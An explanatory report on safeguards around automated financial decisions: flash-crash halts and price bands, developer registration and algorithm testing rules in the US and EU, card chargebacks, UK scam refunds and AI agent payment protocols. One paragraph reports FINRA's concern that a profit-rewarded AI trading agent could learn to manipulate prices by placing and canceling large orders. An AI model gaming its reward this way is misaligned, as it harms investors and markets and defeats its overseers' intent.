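Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. An auction restarted the market three ticks higher, and the price rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes, according to CME Group, the exchange's owner.

The stock market had no such pause, and many shares kept falling. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

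The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some stocks that afternoon to give people time to find buyers. But other exchanges kept trading, and under the 2005 rule they could ignore quotes that were no longer automatic, so orders went to markets where hardly anyone was buying. People still disagree about how much harm this did, but it shows that an exchange gains little by slowing down alone.

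### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010) denied that the mutual fund company's order caused the crash. The fund company made less than 5% of the sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and more than half of its selling took place while prices were rising. The second point agrees with the official report, according to which the company had sold only 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts by 2:45.

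The order could still have been a cause despite these figures, because trading volume exaggerates how much the market could absorb. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders and other short-term dealers never held a combined net position of more than 6,000 contracts during the four days they studied. The company wanted to sell more than 12 times that number. They also found that the high-frequency traders responded to price changes much as they had on the three previous days, while slower market makers changed their behavior.

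*Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) emphasizes a breakdown in arbitrage. Normally, if someone sells heavily on one exchange, arbitrageurs buy there and resell elsewhere, which connects the seller to buyers on every exchange. Seconds before the crash, prices for the same stock drifted unusually far apart across exchanges, so arbitrageurs had probably stopped doing this. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the stocks where arbitrage failed first were also the first to crash. That order fits the theory, though the same fear could have driven away both the arbitrageurs and the other buyers.

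The US government also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large sell orders that he did not intend to fill. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, think it highly unlikely that these orders caused the crash, because Sarao had placed them too far from the current price to have much, if any, effect on later prices. Their findings instead support the earlier official account.

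They are less sure that the five-second pause caused the recovery. During the crash, reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, arrived later and later, so traders saw outdated prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labeling the reports as late, and prices started to recover almost at once. The labeling began shortly after the pause, so either could have brought buyers back.

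If the pause helped, it was probably because buy orders collected during it. The pause lasted five seconds, a quarter of the time the earlier examples allowed for a human review, and the mutual fund company's algorithm kept selling afterwards.

### Price bands and reopening auctions

The exchanges first responded with trial pauses in single stocks, then replaced them with price bands, according to the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019), which made the bands permanent. A band is a range around a stock's average price over the past five minutes, and exchanges must prevent trades outside it. For most of the day, the band extends 5% above and below the average for large companies' shares priced above $3, and 10% for most other shares above that price.

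The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) from the LULD Plan Operating Committee, the exchanges' joint body that runs the system, gives the example of a stock with an average price of $25. Its band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. If the lowest offer falls to $23.75, a 15-second countdown starts. Trading continues normally if buyers take all the shares offered at that price or the sellers cancel. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five.

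In 2025 these countdowns started 97,195 times and led to 10,763 pauses, about 43 per trading day and 22.5% more than in 2024. Nearly nine in ten countdowns ended without a pause, presumably in most cases because software bought the shares or canceled the offers.

Nobody approves individual trades during a pause, and no official chooses the new price. Traders can look for news, check their programs for faults and replace their orders. The listing exchange collects the orders and holds a reopening auction, which finds the price at which the most shares can trade. For a small set of orders, the calculation might look like this:

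| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $23.20 | 1,300 | 400 | 400 |
| $23.40 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| $23.60 | 300 | 1,200 | 300 |

The stock reopens at $23.40, and everyone who trades in the auction gets that price. An order that arrives in the fourth minute does about as well as one that arrives in the first second, so a person has time to think before placing one. Exchanges also use auctions to open trading each morning.

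The exchanges and the SEC set the width of the bands in advance for the whole market. In 2024 the exchanges jointly proposed a change, and the SEC rejected it.

### Stopping the whole market

Market-wide circuit breakers halt all US share trading when the S&P 500 falls too far below the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens at or after 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day. The exchanges introduced the first version in 1988, after the crash of October 1987.

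The current version stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread:

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts appear to have calmed trading without causing harm. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, also found them effective. Exchanges and trading firms have an interest in that conclusion, and nobody can observe how the same four days would have gone without the halts. Prices closed below the 7% threshold on three of the days, but a halt is meant to make trading orderly and cannot remove the reasons for selling.

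The halt on 16 March began one second after the market opened, before most of the index's stocks had completed their opening auctions. Since October 2020, CME has reopened its index futures after such a halt five minutes before shares can trade again, so share traders have a recent price to guide them.

### Halts that make things worse

The prospect of a trading halt can speed up the fall that the halt is meant to slow. Suppose the market is down 6% and will close for the day if the fall reaches 7%. An investor who wants to sell today thinks there is a 30% chance that the market will close first, and that prices would then be 5% lower when it reopens. Waiting would therefore cost 1.5% on average, so it makes sense to sell at once, even for 1% less. That sale pushes the market closer to the 7% limit. Economists call this the magnet effect.

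Trading halts seem to have worsened a sell-off in China's stock market in January 2016. Under a new rule, a 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended trading for the day. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index was down 7% within minutes of reopening from the first halt. The same thing happened on 7 January, when the whole session lasted less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the rule that night.

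The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt investors had good reason to sell quickly, before the second. The first two US thresholds are six points apart, and the market did not reach the second on any of the four days in March 2020 when it hit the first.

On 27 October 1997, a circuit breaker closed the US stock market early after the Dow Jones index fell 550 points, according to a document from the SEC Historical Society. By the following spring, share prices had risen so much that 550 points was only about 6% of the index. The SEC then raised the first threshold to about 900 points, partly because the old limits "might spark panic selling", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*.

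Price bands failed in a different way on 24 August 2015. US share prices fell sharply at the opening, and the bands caused 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and funds, as many as in 30 average trading days in 2025. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, and when some of those shares were not trading, dealers could not tell what a fund was worth and stopped buying it. The fund's price then fell until its trading paused too. In effect, the pauses interrupted the arbitrage that Menkveld considers essential. Some trading also restarted before the new price bands were ready. The exchanges later standardized reopening, which was expected to reduce repeated pauses, according to an article in Markets Media.

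Major US exchanges scheduled their first overnight sessions for 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading* describes a plan for 20% price bands with no automatic pauses, because so few people trade at night. The listing exchange could instead choose to halt a stock for the rest of the session, which would give officials more discretion than they have during the day.

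A price band without a trading pause can keep a stock at the wrong price. Suppose a stock closes at $50 and the band bars trades below $40 that night. If bad news cuts the stock's value to $30, no sensible buyer will pay $40. Participants at a meeting warned the SEC about such unrealistic prices in September, according to *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* (Clancy, 2026).

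### Delays too short for people

IEX, a US stock exchange, delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) by sending it through a long coil of optical fiber. A person takes about 700 times as long to react to a light.

The delay works because IEX's own computer is exempt from it. When prices change elsewhere, IEX can update orders whose prices automatically follow the wider market before a fast trader's message comes out of the coil. Dealers who set their own prices get less help because their cancellations also go through the coil, and delaying everyone equally would not change who wins a race to trade at an outdated price.

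IEX needed the SEC to accept its delay, because the 2005 rule protected a quote only if the exchange responded "immediately". In 2016 the SEC decided that a tiny delay still qualified. Other exchanges therefore could not ignore IEX's quotes, although they had been able to ignore New York's slower ones in 2010. The proposed repeal of the rule would remove that protection.

In 2015, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a bigger change. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then trade them all at one price, like a reopening auction. A 10-microsecond speed advantage would matter only when news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of an interval, which is one time in 10,000 if intervals last a tenth of a second.

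The auction also makes firms compete on price. In the earlier example of a dealer's outdated offer, the fastest firm gained $90. In a batch auction, several firms can bid for the same shares, and their bids push the price toward the shares' new value, so the dealer keeps most of the $90.

The drawback of batch auctions is that traders have to wait to find out whether they have traded, while prices on other exchanges keep moving, so the only exchange to adopt them might lose customers. But a whole market can work this way. Taiwan's stock exchange used batch auctions throughout the day until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. In the final years, the auctions were five seconds apart.

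Auctions held every tenth of a second still leave too little time for human approval, but exchanges could hold them less often. If auctions took place every five minutes, a dealer who needed 20 seconds to approve a new price could do so before the next auction for 93% of news.

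## Registering developers and testing trading algorithms

People don't have time to approve individual orders in a continuous market, but a firm can spend weeks examining a trading program before switching it on. Regulators have therefore paid more attention to the people who build these programs. Before 2017, US share traders generally had to pass an exam on trading rules, but developers of trading programs did not.

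### Who has to register

In 2015, FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulator, proposed closing this gap. In its Federal Register filing (2016), it reported finding algorithms that had manipulated markets or may have broken other securities laws. It also worried that developers could claim they did not have to know their firms' legal duties.

The SEC (2016) approved the rule in April 2016, and FINRA explained it to firms in Regulatory Notice 16-21. The rule took effect on 30 January 2017, according to Mondaq's *FINRA to Expand Registration Requirements for Developers of Algorithmic Trading Strategies*. The requirement is still in force as Rule 1220(b)(4) in FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories*. It covers shares and bonds that convert into shares, but not futures.

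An employee must register as a Securities Trader if they are "primarily responsible" for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy. So must anyone who supervises that work from day to day. FINRA's filing explains how this applies to different jobs:

| Person | Must they register? |
|---|---|
| A lone developer who designs a strategy, writes the code and controls later changes | Yes |
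| A head trader who decides what the strategy should do | Yes |
| A lead developer who runs the team that writes it | Yes |
| A junior developer on that team | Usually not |
| A technician who connects the finished program to the firm's systems | No |
| A member of a committee that approves the idea | No, if a registered person is responsible for defining what the strategy must do |
| An employee who directs an outside company to build an algorithm | Yes |
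| An employee who monitors an algorithm bought ready-made | Yes |

FINRA wanted at least one registered person to understand both the strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the program would obey the law. A lone developer who registers meets this requirement. But the rule does not require a second person to read the code, so the developer's mistakes could go unnoticed unless the firm's testing catches them.

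A modification is generally significant if it changes the code in a way that affects how the strategy works. Changing the benchmark index counts, but changing the supplier of price data generally does not. Smaller changes can still be dangerous, as the missing prices in Citigroup's 2022 accident suggest, and FINRA advises firms to track and test those too.

The rule applies to systems that generate orders or determine how to route them. Programs that only suggest trades to a person are exempt, as are routers that only pass on complete orders. Routers that split orders are covered, so the rule would have applied to Knight Capital's router.

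The FIA Principal Traders Group, which represents firms that trade with their own money, argued that partly automated systems could cause the same problems and should be covered. FINRA decided to start with systems that trade without "material intervention by any person" and consider a wider rule later, but the current rule still uses that definition. A US firm may therefore be able to avoid registering a developer by having a person take a real part in each trade. In the EU, a trader's approval does not exempt a firm from the rules on algorithmic trading.

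### What the exam covers

According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-45*, new registrants must pass a general securities exam and the Series 57, which FINRA introduced for securities traders in January 2016. They must also take continuing education. These requirements are meant to teach developers the rules that traders already have to know, so passing the exams does not show that someone can write reliable software.

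FINRA's best argument for the exam is that a program can work as designed and still break the law. Suppose a program places large buy orders to push up the price, then cancels them before they trade. A tester looking for malfunctions would find none, but the orders are illegal because the firm never meant them to trade. Someone who knows the rules is more likely to notice the problem before the program is built.

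A registered developer also needs a registered supervisor for this work. The developer's usual manager may run a technology department and know little about trading, so FINRA lets firms assign a supervisor from the trading side instead. That person can be a registered trader or a Securities Trader Principal, who must also pass the Series 24 exam for managers. The usual manager does not have to register unless they direct the trading work day to day.

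Susquehanna International Group, a trading firm, argued that requiring developers to register would drive good ones away from brokers and leave less qualified people to write the algorithms. It thought strong automatic controls would prevent more harm. It also suggested training developers without registering them, or having registered colleagues accompany them. FINRA agreed that controls were critical but replied that they could not replace education.

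Whether registering developers would help depends on the type of failure. Knowledge of securities law might stop a developer from designing a manipulative strategy, but it would hardly have helped the technician who missed one of Knight's servers. A technician who only installs software would not have to register anyway.

FINRA asked firms how many people would have to register and how much compliance would cost, but it received no estimates and adopted the rule without them.

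### Testing a program before it trades

FINRA's March 2015 guidance, *Regulatory Notice 15-09*, covers the failures that an exam cannot prevent. It suggests practices for every stage of an algorithm, from writing the first code to live trading.

Under the guidance, when a market maker changes the program that sets its prices, the developer records the change and tries it on a system separate from live trading. Someone who did not write the code also tests it, and the firm reviews the results before approving the new version. The firm keeps the old version in case it needs it again.

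The firm then releases the new program on a small scale, perhaps quoting 100 shares at a time instead of 1,000, and watches its trades in real time. If a fault loses the same amount on each share, the smaller size cuts the loss by 90% while staff look for the cause. The firm increases the size only after good results. It must also be able to switch the program off in a few steps.

Whoever approves the new version has to anticipate the situations it will meet.

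FINRA also suggests writing a short description of what each algorithm is meant to do, so supervisors can understand it without reading the code. Compliance staff should look at algorithms together as well as separately, because two programs that work properly alone may trade with each other by mistake.

The guidance would have addressed several of Knight's failures, including installing software without a second check. But FINRA based it largely on problems it had already investigated, and warns that even firms with reasonable supervision cannot foresee every failure. The practices are suggestions, and a firm that follows all of them may still not meet its legal duties.

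### The European rules

In the EU, the main financial markets law, MiFID II, and the detailed rules in RTS 6 place the duties on firms, and there is no equivalent of the Series 57 exam for developers. A firm must employ enough people with the skills to run, monitor and test its algorithms. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work and stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the details, as ESMA explains in its 2026 briefing.

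Article 17 of MiFID II requires a firm to notify its national regulator, and the regulator of any exchange where it is a member, that it uses algorithmic trading. Its national regulator can ask for descriptions of its strategies, limits and tests. Under Article 48, exchanges must also require members to mark each order that an algorithm generates and to identify the algorithm and the people responsible. After a price crash, investigators can use these records to find out which algorithms sold and who was responsible for them.

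The records are less useful if firms disagree about what counts as one strategy. ESMA warns that one firm may treat trading in many instruments and markets as a single strategy, while another claims to have thousands. Investigators would learn little from the first firm's label, and the second firm would have a huge number of strategies to test. ESMA therefore proposes defining a strategy by its trading objective, such as making markets, and by trading behavior that supervisors can observe.

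A firm must test an algorithm before releasing it and again after each material change. Some tests check that the algorithm communicates properly with the exchange's systems. The firm must also test whether its own systems can process twice the highest number of messages per second they handled in the past six months. This capacity test shows whether the systems can keep running in a busy market, but not whether the algorithm's orders make sense.

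In the EU, someone chosen by senior management must authorize each release of a trading algorithm. The firm must also set advance limits on how many instruments the new algorithm may trade, the size and number of its orders, its positions, and how many markets it may use. FINRA only suggests a small-scale release.

Every year, the firm's risk staff must assess its algorithms, approval process and emergency plans, and write a report for senior management to approve. If the firm has internal auditors, they review the work. ESMA wants firms to go through RTS 6 article by article in this self-assessment and explain why they consider themselves compliant, which makes it harder to hide a weak control behind a general assurance.

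### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), tried to introduce detailed rules but gave up. In 2013, after the 2010 crash and Knight's losses, it asked the industry more than 120 questions about automated trading, according to Faegre Drinker's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*. It proposed the rules in December 2015 as Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT).

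The proposal would have required certain firms that traded automatically with their own money to register with the CFTC, whereas FINRA's rule requires individual developers to register. Those firms would have had to test and monitor their algorithms, and companies at several stages of a trade would have needed pre-trade controls, as Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal* explains.

The most disputed part would have required firms to store their programs' source code and let CFTC and Justice Department staff inspect it without a subpoena, a legal demand that the recipient can challenge in court. Order records show what a program did, but investigators may need its code to find out why. However, the code can be a trading firm's most valuable secret. If it leaked from a government computer, rivals could copy the strategy or trade against it.

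The CFTC revised the proposal in November 2016. Registration would now depend partly on trading volume, with a threshold of 20,000 contracts a day on average. The commissioners would have to approve any demand for source code, but they could use a "special call" instead of a subpoena, which gave firms less protection than opponents wanted. The CFTC never adopted either version.

On 25 June 2020, CFTC commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw Regulation AT and 4–1 to propose a replacement, according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020). In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the CFTC rejected the prescribed controls, the registration requirement and access to source code without a subpoena.

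Heath Tarbert, then the CFTC's chairman, said that Regulation AT would have frozen a set of controls in time, S&P Global reported. The replacement has three principles, all addressed to exchanges:

- They must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading.
- They must apply risk controls to all electronic orders.
- They must tell the CFTC about significant disruptions and how they responded.

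Two commissioners, Rostin Behnam and Dan Berkovitz, opposed the withdrawal, according to Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles*. Behnam thought it set a bad precedent to withdraw a proposal that the commission had issued unanimously. Berkovitz thought the public comments on Regulation AT deserved proper evaluation.

They also disagreed about the replacement, which the CFTC adopted on 8 December 2020 (Rosen, *CFTC approves electronic trading and bankruptcy rulemakings in year's final open meeting*, 2020). Berkovitz voted for it and called it "an incremental step" in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* (2020). Behnam voted against it. He doubted that the principles added anything of substance to the existing rules, and complained in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Electronic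 Trading Risk Principles* that the final version changed only one word of the proposed rules.

Tarbert had a point about prescribed controls, since technical requirements can become outdated. For the same reason, the SEC refused in 2005 to define an "immediate" response in milliseconds. His argument is weaker against registration or a duty to keep source code, because neither depends much on how fast or complex trading becomes.

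The replacement relies on exchanges, which can require members to test their systems. But an exchange mainly sees the orders that reach it, not how a firm wrote the program that sent them. It also earns fees from trading, so it may hesitate to make demands that could send a large customer elsewhere.

### Whether the rules prevent accidents

There is little evidence that any of these rules prevents accidents. FINRA expected registration to reduce misconduct, but it did not estimate in its filing how many violations came from developers' ignorance or how many the exam would prevent. The case for testing is stronger because particular accidents, such as Knight's, show which missing step could have stopped them, although that step may do little to prevent the next accident.

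Later failures show that the rules do not guarantee good controls. Cowen and TD Securities had inadequate limits for more than four years while FINRA's registration rule was in force. Citigroup's London broker left a loosened price check unreviewed for more than two years, although Britain had kept its own version of RTS 6. The rules may still have prevented accidents at other firms, but nobody knows how many.

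Serious accidents are also too rare for simple counts to show whether the rule works. Suppose a market used to have one every four years on average. It would need 12 years without an accident under the rule before chance became an unlikely explanation, since a run that long would have a probability of about 5% at the old rate. If the rule cut the accident rate in half, the chance of 12 accident-free years would still be only about 22%, so a rule that worked well could appear to have failed.

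Regulators could learn more from common mistakes, such as a firm accidentally trading with itself or failing to mark a short sale. FINRA could compare how often these violations occurred before and after a firm's developers registered, or at firms where different percentages of developers had passed the exam. It would have to account for other changes, because a firm that improves its training may also buy better software.

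### Algorithms that keep learning

FINRA and the EU wrote these rules mainly for programs that change when a developer edits them. A machine-learning model can also change when a firm retrains it on new data. FINRA's 2016 definition of a significant modification refers to changes in an algorithm's code, but retraining may change only the numbers inside the model, and that could still make it trade very differently.

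ESMA's briefing lists retraining among the changes after which firms should consider testing again. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

Suppose a firm retrains its model every week, each retraining increases the model's typical order by 2%, and the firm retests only after a change of more than 10%. If the firm compares each version with the previous week's, it will never retest, although the typical order will be 2.8 times as large after a year. If it compares each version with the last one it tested, it will retest after five weeks.

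ESMA also expects trading algorithms to be explainable, and firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. This could be difficult with a large neural network, because its developers may know what they trained it to do but not why it placed a particular order. The EU's AI Act does not currently class trading algorithms as high-risk, though officials review the list of high-risk uses every year. The guidance in ESMA's briefing is not binding (ESMA, 2026).

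FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) takes a similar approach to generative AI. FINRA considers its rules technologically neutral, so they apply to generative AI as they do to any other software. The report suggests that firms test these systems for accuracy and reliability, record which model version they used and when, and have people regularly check the results for errors and bias. Most of this advice is not specifically about trading, and FINRA's member firms most often use generative AI to summarize documents and extract information from them.

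FINRA also warns that an AI agent with a badly designed reward may learn to act against the interests of investors or markets. A trading program rewarded only for profit might learn to place and cancel large orders to move prices in its favor. A registered developer is supposed to recognize this kind of manipulation at the design stage, but in this case no developer would have designed it, so the firm would have to look for it in tests and in the program's live orders.

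So far FINRA has added no new requirements for AI agents. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA only describes how member firms use the agents and reminds firms that existing rules apply. FINRA has also asked firms for feedback that could shape future guidance, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*.

The existing rule may already cover a trader who asks an AI system to write a trading program. When a firm hires an outside company to build an algorithm, the firm's employee who directs the work must register. If FINRA treated the AI system like an outside company, the trader would have to register and take the exam. That would make the trader responsible for the program, though they might not be able to read its code.

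## Reversing decisions and assigning losses afterwards

Testing and registration cannot prevent every mistake, so people also need ways to undo bad decisions or divide the losses. A card issuer can often take a payment back from the merchant months later. Canceling a trade or recovering an instant transfer is much harder, and nobody can undo an ad view.

### A disputed card payment

Suppose a cardholder finds a $200 charge for headphones they never ordered. They tell the issuer, which may ask for details before deciding whether the network's rules allow a dispute. In its 2024 guide for merchants, Visa lists four groups of reasons:

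- fraud, such as the use of a stolen card number
- authorization problems, such as charging a card after the issuer refused
- processing errors, such as charging the customer twice
- consumer disputes, such as goods that never arrived

The issuer sends the dispute to the acquirer, which investigates and, if the claim is valid, takes the $200 from the merchant's account. The merchant can accept the loss or send evidence. A merchant that loses the dispute may lose the headphones as well as the money. If the merchant's account is empty, the acquirer has to pay, so acquirers have a reason to be careful about which merchants they accept.

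When a cardholder disputes an online purchase as fraud, Visa accepts many kinds of evidence from the merchant. The merchant might prove that it delivered the goods to an address that matches the issuer's records, or that someone in the cardholder's household bought them. Visa also lets the merchant cite two earlier purchases, 120 to 365 days old, that the issuer never reported as fraud. Both must share at least two details with the disputed purchase, such as the device and the delivery address. A thief with a newly stolen card number is unlikely to have that history.

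A card payment that software approved in a fraction of a second can stay in dispute for months. The issuer has 120 days to dispute a payment made with a counterfeit Visa card. Mastercard allows the same time for payments the cardholder did not authorize, according to Elavon's *Chargeback reason codes*. On Visa's network, each side then has 30 days to respond at each stage and 10 days to request arbitration, according to Chargeflow's *Visa Chargeback Dispute Rules, Fees & Time Limits (2026 Playbook)* (2026).

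### Who pays for a fraud the issuer approved

Stearns describes an authorization as a guarantee of payment, but the guarantee has conditions. The table shows who usually bears the loss when an issuer approves a Visa payment that turns out to be fraudulent. Visa Secure is a system for checking an online shopper's identity.

| Fraudulent payment | Who usually pays |
|---|---|
| Copy of a chip card, used at a terminal that cannot read chips | Merchant |
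| Online, and Visa Secure confirmed the shopper's identity | Issuer |
| Online, and the merchant tried Visa Secure but the issuer does not take part | Issuer |
| Online, and the merchant did not try to check the shopper's identity | Merchant |

A merchant that uses the safer method generally moves the risk to the issuer. The details vary by region, and a merchant with too much fraud can lose this protection.

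The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* gives the actual division of losses for debit and prepaid cards from large US banks:

| Share of fraud losses | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| Issuers | 59.8% | 28.3% |
| Cardholders | under 2% | 21.8% |

Issuers decide which payments to approve, but in 2023 they bore little more than a quarter of the losses. Merchants bore 65.1% of the losses on purchases made without the physical card, which were mostly online.

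The earlier threshold of about 9% for the headphones assumed that a fraud would cost the bank the full $200. If the bank instead expects to bear 35% of the loss, the largest average share not borne by merchants, a fraud costs it $70. With a false decline still costing $20, the threshold rises to 20/90, or about 22%. A bank that counted only its own losses would therefore approve many payments that lose money once merchants' losses are included.

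Individual payments can differ widely from the averages, because one party often bears the whole loss. If Visa Secure confirmed the shopper's identity, the bank's threshold is again 9%. If the merchant skipped the check, the bank risks little of its own money, which helps explain why merchants run fraud checks too.

Part of the rise in cardholders' share comes from prepaid cards, where they bore 56.3% of the losses. But Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed excluded prepaid cards and still found that cardholders were losing more, both in shops and online. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, their losses from in-person fraud rose by 80 cents per $10,000 spent between 2021 and 2023, while merchants' and issuers' losses fell. Hayashi does not know which cardholders bear these losses, but cites research showing that financially vulnerable people are more likely to suffer them.

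A customer whose bank wrongly refuses a purchase has even less protection. None of Visa's dispute reasons covers a false decline, since there is no payment to reverse. The customer can try another card or complain to the bank, and the merchant may lose the sale. Liability gives banks a financial reason to avoid approving fraud, but only the fear of losing customers and fees discourages them from refusing too many honest people.

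### People and software in the dispute process

Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. Card payments worth $34 billion ended in chargebacks in 2025, according to *Chargebacks* (Apgar, 2026), a Mastercard-sponsored report.

Having people spend 20 minutes on each of Visa's disputes would take about 20,000 full-time employees. Having them spend 20 seconds on every Mastercard payment before approving it would take 494,000. Reviewing only disputed payments therefore lets far fewer people spend 60 times as long on each case, but it misses any mistake that nobody disputes.

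This work is also becoming automated. In April 2026 Visa announced a tool that uses generative AI to write merchants' replies to disputes and predicts whether the merchants will win. Another tool summarizes merchants' documents for the issuer's analysts, so an analyst could read an AI summary of a reply that AI also wrote. Disputes don't have to be answered within seconds, so the main reason for using AI is to reduce labor costs.

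### Repaying scam victims in Britain

A chargeback works because the merchant has an account with an acquirer, which must pay if the merchant cannot. A fraudster who receives an instant transfer can empty the account and disappear. In 2025, Brazilian banks returned only 9% of the disputed money in cases they accepted as fraud on Pix, the country's instant payment system. Britain makes banks repay many victims whether or not the banks recover the money.

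The rule applies to authorized push payment scams, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending a transfer. The customer approved each of these payments in advance, but that did not prevent the fraud.

Since 7 October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to repay eligible scam victims up to £85,000 per claim. The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it each pay half. They can refuse if the customer was complicit or particularly careless, and can deduct up to £100 unless the customer is vulnerable. The scheme excludes card payments, international transfers and cryptocurrency transactions, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The regulator had planned a £415,000 limit but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected. The lower limit covers more than 99% of eligible claims in full, apart from any deduction, according to Frontier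 Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026).

By the end of March 2026, victims had received £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible cases, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026). Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days. They rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had not taken enough care, and the PSR saw no sign that people had become significantly less cautious.

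The 88% figure leaves out claims that firms judged ineligible. Firms accepted 301,500 of about 438,300 claims as eligible and rejected the rest, almost a third. Some of the rejected claims were ordinary disputes with sellers, but firms also save money when they reject a claim. Customers who disagree with a decision can complain to the independent Financial Ombudsman Service.

Frontier Economics, which the PSR hired to evaluate the policy, used a broader measure that includes scams outside the scheme. By that measure, the share of losses repaid rose from 54% to 65%. Repayment rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, though differences in record-keeping explain some of the variation.

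The evaluation also found that the value of these scams was about 21% lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims. Their total repayments stayed about the same, because they repaid a larger share of a smaller loss.

Sharing the cost may have helped, because before the rule, the bank that held the swindler's account had much less reason to look for suspicious incoming payments. But the rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected firms to compare them with. It relied partly on evidence that fraud fell most at firms where it had been highest. That fits the theory, but unusually high rates often fall toward the average anyway. Swindlers may also have moved to payments the scheme does not cover.

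UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported that this kind of fraud rose by 19% in 2025. It dates a scam by when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics dates it by when the scam happens. Someone who falls for a fake investment in 2023 may not notice until 2025, so both figures can be right. For the same reason, the first-year results are weak evidence about long-running scams. The PSR (2026) plans to consult on changes to the scheme in December 2026.

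### Canceled trades and bad ad views

Canceling a trade can harm someone who did nothing wrong. Suppose someone buys a $40 share for $15 during a crash and resells it for $39 a few minutes later. If the exchange cancels only the first trade, the buyer has sold a share they do not own and may have to pay $40 to replace it. Exchanges therefore need a clear rule about which trades to cancel, and the sooner they decide, the fewer later trades will depend on the canceled ones.

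Under the 60% rule that exchanges used after the crash of May 2010, someone who sold a $40 share for $15 would get it back, but someone who sold it for $17 would not. Exchanges should have fewer such trades to cancel today because of price bands. A firm whose software buys the wrong shares at ordinary prices usually has to keep them or sell them at a loss, as Knight Capital did.

To get a refund for a bad ad view, an advertiser first has to find out about it, which is difficult without page-by-page records.

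How quickly people discover an error has little to do with how easily they can reverse it. A trading firm often notices an error within minutes but rarely gets its money back, while a cardholder may take weeks to notice a fraud and still recover the full amount. The table compares typical errors, using card and transfer amounts calculated from Federal Reserve and PSR figures.

| Field | Size of a single error | Can anyone reverse it? | Who pays | How soon someone knows |
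|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | About $70 for a fraud on a US debit card; a lost sale for a false decline | Fraud often, for about four months; a false decline only if the customer tries again | Merchant, issuer or cardholder | Days or weeks for fraud; perhaps never for a false decline |
| Fraud checks on bank transfers | About £1,200 per eligible UK scam claim | Rarely, once the money has moved on | In Britain, mostly the two payment firms | Minutes to years |
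| Ad auctions | A cent or less, plus any harm to the advertiser's reputation | The payment, but not the view | Advertiser, unless it gets a refund | Often never |
| Electronic trading | From a fraction of a cent per share to hundreds of millions of dollars | Only at extreme prices | Usually the firm that sent the order | Often within minutes |

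## AI agents that pay, buy advertising and trade

When a shopper taps a card, the shopper has decided to buy, and software decides whether to approve the payment. Payment companies are now preparing for purchases in which an AI agent also decides to buy. Advertisers and investors can also give an agent a goal and let it place the orders.

### One purchase under Google's protocol

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules for purchases by AI agents. The first version covered purchases that the customer confirms at the checkout. On 28 April 2026, Google released version 0.2 and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes security standards. According to Google, version 0.2 added purchases made while the customer is away, such as limited tickets bought the moment they go on sale.

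AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* follows an agent that buys a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. The agent first turns the customer's request into two "mandates", which are signed records of what it may do:

| | Checkout mandate, for the shop | Payment mandate, for the payment companies |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One pair of the gold sneakers | Not listed |
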